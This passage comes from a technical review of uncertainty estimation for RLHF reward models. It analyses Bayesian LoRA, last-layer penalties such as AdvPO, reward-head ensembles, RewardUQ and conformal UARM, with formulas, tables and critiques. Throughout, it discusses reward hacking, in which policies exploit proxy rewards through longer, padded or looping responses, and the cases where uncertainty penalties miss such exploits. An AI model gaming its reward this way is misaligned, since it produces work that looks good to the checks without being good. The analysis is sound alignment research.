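The last three test sets come from outside the training data, and the Bayesian model had its largest gain on one of them. With Gemma 2, a newer base model of about the same size, the gains over a single model were smaller, at 2.7 points on held-out Unified-Feedback and 3.6 on HHH-Alignment. Best-of-n sampling overoptimized the standard reward model as the KL divergence grew, while the Bayesian model's reward stayed in line with the gold reward.

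These results are good evidence that the model scores responses well. They don't test whether its posterior is wide where its scores are wrong, since accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. The pressure towards zero may explain much of the benefit. On a test set where the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. A reward model with less bias towards length would be less prone to overoptimization even if its uncertainty estimates were useless.

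Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, estimated a posterior over the preference probability itself. Their reward model reads N example comparisons before it judges a new pair, and it gives each response a utility and a confidence. The difference in utilities sets the mean μ of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over values between 0 and 1, and the two confidences set its concentration τ. A higher τ means a narrower distribution. During training, a penalty with weight λ/N keeps this distribution close to a uniform prior. (This λ is unrelated to the Laplace prior precision.)

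They report a lower calibration error than a language model used as a judge, on preferences about moral dilemmas. That test measured whether the predictions followed the mix of preferences in the examples, and so it concerns μ. Their own theorem suggests that τ may carry little information about individual responses. For a uniform prior, the values that minimize the training loss on a comparison are

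$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the best τ for every training pair is 3 after one example and 18 after sixteen. It depends on the number of examples, not on how unusual the responses are. A real network won't reach this optimum exactly, and its τ may well vary on unfamiliar responses, but nothing in the training loss makes that variation track the error.

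Measurements of Bayesian LoRA methods under distribution shift are easier to find for multiple-choice questions than for rewards. In *Bayesian-LoRA*'s experiments on Llama 2 7B, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest average calibration error, at 4.8 percentage points compared with 5.0 for the paper's own method, but its accuracy was 1.8 points lower.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results under distribution shift for C-LoRA, another method that estimates uncertainty through the adapters, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on elementary science questions:

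| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 86.9% | 6.5 |
| Other school science, harder set | 81.6% | 7.1 |
| Other school science, easier set | 85.5% | 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 26.5 |
| Physics | 40.4% | 30.3 |

The calibration error hardly changed on the other school science questions but rose to four or five times its original size on chemistry and physics. The model answered only 40% of the physics questions correctly, and if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on them was about 71%.

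## Uncertainty from the last layer alone during reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues published Laplace-LoRA results only for best-of-n sampling. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) reports reinforcement learning experiments with an uncertainty estimate that takes less compute. The estimate is calculated from the features that feed the reward model's final layer, and it rose during training as the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward. Penalizing this uncertainty also produced better policies, although part of the improvement came from other training changes. Other groups put several final layers on one shared network, with mixed results. All these methods work only if the features change when a response is unfamiliar.

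### A score for unfamiliar features

Let z be the features that the reward model's last layer receives for a response. The score is

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{z^{\top} M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(z_i^{+}z_i^{+\top} + z_i^{-}z_i^{-\top}\big)$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, λ keeps M invertible, and b sets the overall size. M is large in directions that the training responses often occupied, so U is small for responses with similar features.

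The developer inverts M once, after training the reward model. Each new response then needs one multiplication by the inverse, which takes about 17 million operations for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,096 features. The reward model needs billions of operations to read a single token. Hahami and colleagues see another advantage in Bayesian last layers, whose Gaussian posterior makes the variance penalty exact.

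U resembles the last-layer Laplace formula, but it sums over the training responses instead of the differences between chosen and rejected ones. U can therefore be low for a response with a feature that appeared in training, even if no comparison tested that feature. In the three-weight example, suppose half of the 100 prompts are about medicine. For a medical response that answers the question, the Laplace standard deviation is 1.04, while U with b = 1 is 0.12. The smaller number is more useful here, since feature 2 never affects the choice between two responses to one prompt. But suppose feature 2 stood for a formal tone, and the two training responses to a prompt always matched in tone. If the policy made its answers more formal, U would still be 0.12, even though the comparisons gave no information on whether people liked the formal tone.

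U also measures distance from zero rather than from a typical response. If one feature lies between 9 and 11 in all 1,000 training responses and b = 1, U is about 0.03 for a new response with the value 10 but only about 0.006 for one with the value 2, which is far outside the training range. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar penalty, with a matrix built from the starting policy's responses. It adds a reference vector so that the penalty better reflects how far a response deviates from those responses.

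### The error that the theorem sets aside

Zhang, Ton and colleagues justify U with a theorem. For an infinitely wide network trained on comparisons, the gap between the true and estimated reward is at most U plus a constant, with high probability. Their proof splits the error into a part from wrong weights in the final layer, which U bounds, and a part from the features, which the constant bounds. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response.

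However, only the bound on the feature error is the same for every response. The error could be large for looping text and small for a fluent answer, so dropping this constant leaves out the errors that a last-layer method cannot detect.

They defend this by arguing that pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a network features that generalize well, whereas the final layer depends entirely on the preference data. They cite experiments in which retraining only a network's final layer on a small clean dataset made the network much less reliant on misleading cues. Those experiments show only that the features contained the information needed for the inputs tested. An unfamiliar input can still get features similar to those of familiar inputs, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the training objective of a related method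 directly encourages this.

### Uncertainty and the reward gap during training

Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested U by first training two gold reward models with 13 billion parameters, one for dialogue and one for Reddit summaries. They used the gold models to label pairs of responses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and trained proxy reward models with 7 billion parameters on the result. They then trained policies, also with 7 billion parameters, for 1,500 PPO steps without a KL penalty, a setup that encourages overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they recorded the policy's responses along with their proxy reward, gold reward and uncertainty.

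On both tasks, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. For comparison, Zhang, Ton and colleagues used an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, chosen to match the single proxy in total size. The ensemble's standard deviation followed the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models did not help. They suggest that 3-billion-parameter models are too small to capture the preferences well. If so, the comparison favours U partly because U came from a larger reward model. They also plotted an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but the only advantage they claim for U over it is that U needs fewer computing resources.

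They tried a Gaussian process on the features of 2,000 training examples as well. Its uncertainty tracked the gap about as well as U on dialogue. On summaries, it rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed, and for this reason they preferred U. (An early rise is not necessarily a mistake, because a policy can move into unfamiliar territory before its rewards go wrong.)

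This is the most direct evidence that a last-layer uncertainty responds to overoptimization, but it is weaker than a correlation between error and variance across individual responses at a single point in training would be. The plots combine samples from the whole run. The gap and U both rise over time, so they would appear related even if, at any one step, U were unrelated to which responses the proxy overrated. Summary length, which doubled in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, might also have tracked the gap. Zhang, Ton and colleagues do not report a correlation within a single step.

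### One worst-case final layer for the whole policy

Instead of penalizing each response separately, Zhang, Ton and colleagues propose an objective that they call adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). It considers every set of final-layer weights φ that is plausible given the data and optimizes the policy against the worst one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(\phi-\hat\phi)^{\top}M(\phi-\hat\phi)\,\le\, b^2}\ \phi^{\top} g \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

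Here φ̂ is the trained final layer, and g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus the average for a set of reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. Subtracting the references keeps the objective from becoming too cautious, because it rewards the policy for moving towards known good answers.

The inner minimum has a closed form. The worst weights differ from φ̂ in the direction −M⁻¹g, as far as the constraint allows, which leaves

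$$\hat\phi^{\top} g - b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}$$

The joint penalty has the same form as U but applies to the average features, so it is never larger than the average of the separate penalties. Suppose there are ten unfamiliar features, M is 1 in each of those directions, and each feature appears in a different tenth of the policy's responses and in none of the references. With b = 1, the separate penalties average 1, while the joint penalty is √(10 × 0.1²), or about 0.32. If all the responses had the same unfamiliar feature, both penalties would be 1. AdvPO therefore penalizes responses less when they depart from the references in many different directions than when they all depart in the same direction, as when every summary gets longer.

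In the gold-model experiment, AdvPO kept the gold reward high while ordinary PPO overoptimized. AdvPO also kept the policy closer to its starting point, and the PPO baseline had no KL penalty, so a well-chosen KL penalty might have done as well.

### Final quality

Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons, with a KL penalty in every run, and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted if its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. These are the percentages of wins and losses, with ties making up nearly all of the rest:

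| Policy | Opponent | Dialogue, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| U penalty on each response | PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| U penalty on each response | penalty from an ensemble of three 3B models | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO | PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO | AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |
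| AdvPO | U penalty on each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO | penalty from an ensemble of five LoRA models | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |

The margin between wins and losses has a standard error of about 5 to 6 points on dialogue (200 prompts) and 7 to 10 points on summaries (100 Reddit posts). The plain penalty's 6.5-point lead over PPO on dialogue could easily be chance, but its 20-point lead on summaries is more than two standard errors.

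Much of AdvPO's success on summaries comes from its reference responses. It beat PPO by 57 points, but it beat PPO with the same references by only 16. It also beat AdvPO without references by 57 points.

The choice of final policies also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is likely to be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. The uncertainty may therefore have helped mainly by showing when to stop training. That is useful, but a developer could also use uncertainty to decide when to stop ordinary PPO.

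### Several final layers on one network

An ensemble can also vary only the last layer. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs, each with three members. A full ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models has 21 billion parameters. A linear-layer ensemble trains one network with three heads, which adds about 8,000 parameters to a single model. The LoRA ensemble gives each member its own head and small adapter.

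Averaging linear heads at scoring time gives nothing that a single head could not. If the heads have weights φ₁ to φ_K and the mean of those weights is φ̄, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \phi_k^{\top} z = \bar\phi^{\top} z, \qquad u^2 = z^{\top} S z$$

where S is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. The average is exactly the score of one reward model with the head φ̄. The variance has the same form as U², but S has rank at most K − 1. With three heads and 4,096 features, the ensemble's uncertainty ignores any change in the features along 4,094 of the 4,096 directions.

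Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that every kind of ensemble raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a policy's responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline. They plotted these win rates without listing them. In best-of-n sampling, the full and LoRA ensembles did best. In PPO, where the full ensemble took too much memory to run, the LoRA ensemble did best. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the PPO policies scored as follows:

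| Reward ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-layer | 4.73 | 3.67 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA | 4.86 | 3.84 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

(The paper also lists a full ensemble at 4.16, which is puzzling because it could not run PPO with one.)

Their explanation is that a shared network may considerably limit the diversity of the members. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference in average score is about one standard error, if the margins are standard errors, and they did not measure how much the members disagreed. They also trained the LoRA ensemble in two stages, first on simulated preferences with the whole network trainable, then on human preferences with only the heads and adapters trainable. Finishing on human data might have helped by itself. The ensembles' rewards were plain averages, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation made no significant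 difference. *RewardUQ* points out that the study covers only the quality of the final policies, not the uncertainty itself.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, got a more favourable result for shared networks. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They then trained a policy of the same size with PPO for 15 epochs and scored it with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, but the three-head model prevented this and reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models, averaged over three seeds.

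The three-head model also took much less computation to train. It needed one pass over the comparisons, while the three separate models needed three passes each, or nine in total. When the separate models had only one pass each, their ensemble no longer prevented overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that more than about three heads may add noise instead of useful diversity.

They also plotted calibration and found that the lowest score was miscalibrated, but did better than predicted when it was very confident. They did not check whether the heads disagreed more about the responses they scored wrongly. They cited Gleave and Irving's finding that uncertainty correlates weakly with error, and attributed it partly to the use of a shared network with separate heads. However, Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the whole network for each ensemble member.

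### Ten heads on one Gemma model

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward heads that share one network disagree. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 comparisons, added nine more heads, then froze the network and trained only the ten heads. Fine-tuning the model took 51 hours, and training the heads took 7. The ensemble took up about 9 gigabytes, while ten separate models would need roughly 90.

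They then scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The median variance across the ten heads was above 3.8 in every part, and some responses had variances of 10 or more. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a change of 2 in the reward difference moves a Bradley–Terry prediction from 50% to 88%. The heads also disagreed about the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so the variance was not only due to constant offsets between heads.

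The disagreement may come mostly from the heads' random starting weights, as it did for the unseen feature in the three-weight example. The heads trained for about 2,060 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001. With their optimizer, each weight could move by only about 0.01 to 0.02, similar in size to a typical starting weight. Banerjee and colleagues did not compare the variance with the error of individual scores, so the large variances don't show that the heads disagree more where the errors are larger.

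They used the variance σ² to make it more expensive for the policy to change the probability of uncertain responses. In their PPO objective, σ² multiplies the KL penalty for each response. For a fixed prompt, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big)$$

where μ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula in the paper leaves out μ(x).) If σ² is very large, the response ends up with about 37% of its starting probability, whatever its reward. Subtracting the variance from the reward would instead push that probability towards zero.

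Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty, then scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They set the KL coefficients so that both groups moved about equally far from the starting policy. The average reward was 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-weighted version, a difference within the noise. The variance-weighted policies were much more consistent, with the variance of the reward across policies falling from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share that did worse than the starting policy falling from 29% to 5%.

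This is a real gain for a developer who can do only one training run. The result is weak evidence about overoptimization, because training lasted only 192 steps and responses had at most 32 tokens. The theoretical guarantee of lower risk assumes that reward errors are independent across responses and average to zero, so it doesn't cover errors that all ten heads inherit from the shared network.

### Shifts that the features do and do not register

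The rise of U during PPO shows that heavy optimization can change the last-layer features enough for a penalty to detect it. Yu and colleagues provide similar evidence from best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden features on ordinary responses to school mathematics problems, and used its prediction error as a penalty. At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on those problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard, a set of unrelated reasoning tasks. Predicting the features of a random network instead was much less effective, so the reward model's own features carry useful information about unfamiliarity. But ranking responses by the penalty alone gave 80.3% on the mathematics problems and 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so much of the benefit may come from preferring typical responses.

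None of these experiments isolates responses that the reward model overrates while their features look normal. An average over many responses can rise even if one kind of bad response goes undetected, and optimization favours that kind. A direct test would count how many of the responses with the largest gap between proxy and gold reward had a low U. Zhang, Ton and colleagues had the data for this test but did not report this count.

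Comparisons with methods that can vary the earlier layers are the next best evidence, but their results conflict. The LoRA ensemble's small lead over the linear-layer ensemble is consistent with shared features hiding some errors. AdvPO's large lead over a LoRA ensemble suggests otherwise, but AdvPO also had reference responses and a different objective. Ahmed and colleagues found no clear disadvantage to sharing a network, though their separate models also started from one pretrained model, so both ensembles could have missed the same errors.

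A last-layer penalty can also fail on a shift that the features do capture. In the earlier example of summary length, the slope was 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. U grows only in proportion to length, as the reward does, unlike a variance penalty, so the penalty never exceeds the reward if b is below 10. The largest b that Zhang, Ton and colleagues tried was about 3.9.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured both feature distance and ensemble disagreement. They prepared three 14-billion-parameter policies, holding each close to its starting point with a different strength, and then optimized them on school mathematics problems against three bootstrapped reward models. The more tightly they had held a policy, the closer its responses were to the reward models' training data in the last hidden layer. But the ensemble's average standard deviation rose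 as the policies were held more tightly, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, and so did their measure of reward hacking. A penalty on feature distance would therefore have been smallest for the policy with the most hacking.

This is weak evidence. With three policies, a perfect ordering in a given direction arises by chance one time in six. The measure of hacking uses rewards divided by their starting values, and in one run the gap between the two rewards reached minus three million. The measure of distance is the angle between a response's features and the average of the training examples, which is cruder than U.

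## The side-by-side comparisons of 2026

Most researchers who test reward-model uncertainty compare one method with baselines they chose themselves, on their own models and data. Their results are therefore hard to combine and cannot show, for example, whether a last-layer method would have beaten the ensembles of Coste and colleagues on the same task. Two studies from 2026 each compared several methods on the same test. In February, *RewardUQ* compared dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation and two kinds of ensemble. In June, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with a dozen others, including dropout and a deep ensemble, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Both studies scored responses from existing datasets, so neither tested the methods under optimization pressure.

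### Four methods on one benchmark

Two of the methods in *RewardUQ* freeze the language model and train only the layers on top of it. One is an ensemble of 20 multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), each with two layers of 128 units. The other is a Bayesian linear head, a last-layer Laplace approximation.

The other two methods also change the language model. One is an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. The other trains a policy directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and computes rewards from it with 20 random dropout masks on its final features.

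They started from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen 3 models, which have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

The researchers used three training sets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; a Skywork dataset, with 77,000; and the data behind the Tulu 3 model, with 273,000. They always tested on RewardBench. They tuned settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate only on UltraFeedback, discarding those with poor calibration and keeping the one with the best ranking score, a measure they introduced for this study.

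### A worked ranking score

For the ranking score, each response gets an interval that extends m standard deviations either side of its reward, where m is a multiplier that the researchers chose. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap, which means that

$$\frac{|r(x,A) - r(x,B)|}{u(x,A) + u(x,B)} > m$$

where u is the stated standard deviation. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and let CT and CF be the numbers of those that are confident. The score is

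$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{CT}{T + 0.2\,F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2\,T}$$

The 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. At 0, the score would depend only on the shares of right and wrong predictions that are confident, so a model that was right 60% of the time could tie with one that was right 95% of the time. At 1, the score would be the difference between CT and CF as a share of all comparisons.

Suppose a reward model predicts 1,000 comparisons and gets 800 right. The table shows its score with three different interval widths:

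| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Errors among confident predictions | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 400 | 40 | 9% | 0.37 |
| Narrower | 700 | 120 | 15% | 0.50 |
| Zero width | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.40 |

The first score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.48 − 0.11. Narrowing the intervals raises the score, even though a larger share of the confident predictions are then wrong. The model in the last row reports no uncertainty, yet it scores higher than the model with wide intervals, which flags 160 of its 200 errors but also half of its correct predictions.

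Accuracy alone also changes the score substantially. A model with zero-width intervals scores 0.24 at 70% accuracy and 0.40 at 80%. A higher score may therefore reflect better uncertainty estimates, more accurate rewards or a better choice of m.

### Calibration of the bounds

*RewardUQ* also tests whether the intervals are wide enough. The intervals of the two rewards give upper and lower bounds on the preference probability. If response A has a reward of 1, response B has a reward of 0, and each interval extends 0.5 either way, the plausible difference ranges from 0 to 2, so the probability that people prefer A lies between 50% and 88%.

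To check the upper bounds, the researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average bound with how often the response in question actually won. With M bins, the expected bound calibration error is

$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(f_m - \bar p_m,\ 0\big)$$

where f_m is the frequency of wins in bin m and p̄_m the average upper bound. If the average bound is 88% and the responses win 92% of the time, the bin contributes an error of 0.04, weighted by its share of the comparisons. If they win 60% of the time, it contributes nothing. The lower bounds need no separate check, because a lower bound for A over B is an upper bound for B over A.

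The measure detects only intervals that are too narrow. A method that gave every response an enormous interval would have an error of zero, because no frequency can exceed an upper bound of 100%. The measure also misses the double counting of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, because double counting widens the bounds and wider bounds can only lower the error.

The ranking score does penalize very wide intervals, because they leave few predictions confident. Using both measures is a more reasonable test than using either alone, but it still cannot show whether the intervals widen where the errors are larger.

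### The starting model mattered more than the method

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the MLP ensemble on UltraFeedback, the only dataset on which the researchers tuned the hyperparameters. The MLP ensemble may therefore depend more on tuning.

The starting model made a bigger difference. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen 3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features to the task. The Bayesian head's lead presumably comes mainly from the runs with Skywork models. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the researchers conclude that many of them could have got better results with a model already tuned for rewards.

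This is good practical advice, but it is little evidence about uncertainty. Part of the gain comes from accuracy, which directly raises the ranking score. With the Skywork models, the researchers also found a larger number of confident correct predictions and a better balance between confident correct and confident wrong ones. A model with better-separated rewards would show the same pattern even if it assigned every response the same uncertainty, because larger reward differences exceed the intervals more often.

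Larger models brought diminishing returns. Their accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but their confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in larger models.

The four methods had similar calibration. In the two Qwen 3 models the researchers examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error was below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, the expected calibration error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The 0.10 limit is loose, since a model that is 75% confident and right 65% of the time has an error that large. The smaller model's predictions clustered near 50%, and its confident predictions were slightly overconfident.

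The exception was the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, where the bound error rose sharply and the ranking score was also poor. The researchers suggest that it overfitted, which is plausible because each head has about 670,000 weights at that size, compared with about 150,000 on the smallest model, while the number of comparisons stays the same. The members of an overfitted ensemble can make similar wrong predictions, which gives narrow intervals around them. It is unknown whether the LoRA ensemble or dropout would have had the same problem, because neither was run on models above 4 billion parameters.

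### Where the comparison is uneven

The multiplier m was 2 for the MLP ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. *RewardUQ* does not explain the difference and gives no value for the LoRA ensemble. In the worked example, changing the width alone moved the score from 0.37 to 0.50, so some of the gaps between methods may come from the multipliers.

The researchers could easily have avoided this by plotting confident correct predictions against confident wrong ones at every cutoff and comparing the methods' curves. For any one method, changing m only moves the cutoff along a fixed ordering of the comparisons, ranked by the ratio of the reward difference to the summed uncertainties. An ordinary reward model with the same interval for every response would have been a good fifth entry, because it would show how much of each score comes from reward differences alone.

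The Bayesian head also leaves the factors p(1−p) out of the curvature matrix. Along well-covered directions, this makes its reported standard deviation at most half what the Laplace formula gives. With the smaller multiplier as well, the intervals there are at most an eighth as wide as the usual two-standard-deviation Laplace intervals. The distortion is largest along directions that the training data covers mostly with easy comparisons, where p(1−p) is small, so these directions appear much better known than they are.

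As printed in the paper, the prior also differs between training and the uncertainty formula. Training minimizes the average loss over n comparisons plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². Multiplying by n gives a prior precision of nλ, but the curvature matrix uses λ. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the prior standard deviation in a direction that the data do not constrain is 0.04 in training and 10 in the uncertainty formula. This may explain why the Bayesian head worked best with a small multiplier. The accidental mismatch in scaling also strongly affects the ratio between the head's uncertainty on unfamiliar and familiar features.

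The researchers left out policy optimization because, they argue, reinforcement learning adds so many other influences that it would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and finding good estimates in isolation is a better starting point. That is a fair reason to run the isolated test first, but RewardBench only measures which of two existing responses scores higher. A method can do well on it and still give small uncertainties to the looping or overlong text that optimization produces.

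### Error on the most confident half

Pan and colleagues used datasets with a numerical rating for each response, which let them measure the error of a single reward. The ratings covered helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. Every method started from the same Llama 3 reward model with a small network on top.

Pan and colleagues ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty and measured the error on the half with the lowest uncertainty. They reported the mean squared error (MSE) and R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain. The baseline was a model without uncertainty estimates, scored on random halves. UARM is their proposed method.

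| Method | HelpSteer, MSE | HelpSteer, R² | UltraFeedback, MSE | UltraFeedback, R² | PKU-SafeRLHF, MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 0.357 | 1.481 | 0.563 | 0.173 | 0.850 |
| MC dropout | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.949 | 0.607 | 0.073 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.473 | 0.632 | 0.110 | 0.881 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.543 | 0.383 | 0.794 | 0.013 | 0.985 |

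Dropout and the ensemble had the same squared error on HelpSteer. The ensemble's error was half of dropout's on UltraFeedback, but dropout's was a third lower than the ensemble's on PKU-SafeRLHF. The ensemble had a slightly higher R² on all three datasets.

MSE and R² give different results because the methods selected different responses. R² equals 1 − MSE/V, where V is the variance of the ratings in the selected half, so V can be calculated from the table. On PKU-SafeRLHF, V was about 1.15 for a random half, 0.92 for the ensemble's half and 0.53 for dropout's. Dropout chose responses with similar ratings, for which even a crude prediction has a small error. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's half varied least, with V at 1.3 compared with 2.4 for dropout's half and 3.4 for a random half.

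On UltraFeedback, the ensemble's selection cut the squared error by 68%, but the unexplained share of the variation fell only from 44% to 37%. For dropout on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unexplained share fell from 15.0% to 13.7%. Most of the improvement over a random half therefore comes from avoiding responses with unusual ratings. This lowers the average error but would help less against an optimizer, which looks for responses with unusually high scores. The uncertainty estimate would then have to identify which of those scores are wrong.

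The comparison also mixes the accuracy of each method's predictions with the quality of its uncertainty estimates. A deep ensemble averages its members' predictions, which usually improves accuracy, so it could have a lower error on the half of the test set where it is most confident even if its uncertainties were useless. The table gives each method's error only on its confident half, and adding the error on the whole test set would have separated the two effects. The table also gives no margins of error, so the small differences in R² could be noise.

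Pan and colleagues list a Bayesian last-layer method, variational Bayesian last layers, among their baselines, but it does not appear in their table of results. Results for such a method would have linked this study to *RewardUQ*.

### Conformal intervals for rewards

Uncertainty-aware reward modeling (UARM) estimates an interval directly from the ratings, without a posterior over the weights. The reward model outputs several quantiles of the rating a response might receive, and the median serves as the reward. Conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to determine how wide the interval needs to be.

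If the model outputs 11 quantiles, they divide the possible ratings into 10 bands with about 10% probability each. For each response in a held-out calibration set, Pan and colleagues count how many adjacent bands it takes to include the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that many bands. With 999 calibration responses and a target of 90% coverage, they take the 900th smallest count. If that count is nine, the interval for any new response is its narrowest block of nine bands.

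If the new response comes from the same distribution as the calibration responses, its count is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This guarantee holds however bad the reward model is, because a bad model gets wider intervals.

The symmetry fails once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, because the overrated responses the new policy favours tend to have high counts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimization may affect reliability, and they leave calibration during training to future work. They also prove a stronger guarantee that covers each kind of response separately, but it assumes that the quantiles are close to correct and that the calibration set is very large.

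A second reason to doubt that the width would grow on unfamiliar responses is that the quantiles describe how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Pan and colleagues say that the interval widens where ratings are sparse, but this concerns unlikely ratings for a given response and does not imply a wide interval for a response unlike any in the training data. For such a response, the network extrapolates the quantiles as it would any other output.

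Their planned use of the intervals is in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. In their illustration, a padded answer gets a reward of 20 and a concise, helpful one gets 8, in a group with an average of 9. The padded answer's advantage is +1.66 and the helpful one's is −0.15, so training would reinforce padding. UARM multiplies each advantage by

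$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \nu_i}$$

where ν_i is the noise variance that the interval implies for response i, and s² is the group's variance after subtracting the average noise.

The printed formula for converting interval width to noise overestimates the noise. A Gaussian interval that extends z standard deviations either side of the mean is 2z standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the whole width by z, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated variance. If the group's variance is 3, with 2 from real differences and 1 from noise, the formula estimates the noise variance at 4 and leaves nothing for real differences. The advantages would then shrink almost to zero.

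The paper's experiments cover only offline prediction, with no reinforcement learning run to show whether this matters in practice. The abstract nevertheless states that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO. The limitations section leaves broader tests of online RLHF to future work.

### Dropout on ordinary reward models

In both studies, dropout carried some information about error. It always did better than random selection in Pan and colleagues' table, and it was about as well calibrated as the other methods in *RewardUQ*. Neither study shows that dropout is better than an ensemble. In *RewardUQ*, dropout did better than the frozen-feature methods on general-purpose models, but that advantage could come entirely from training the whole language model. That study also tested dropout on a policy's implied rewards, whereas most developers have a separate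 reward model.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, applied dropout to four widely used reward models. They point out that developers usually train reward models without dropout. The Bayesian justification for dropout applies to networks trained with it, so for these models the spread of their scores under dropout is only a rough substitute for epistemic uncertainty.

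They aimed to correct oversensitivity, the tendency of reward models to give different scores to equally good answers. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and the men's doubles champion Robert Farah at −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, who did not win, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

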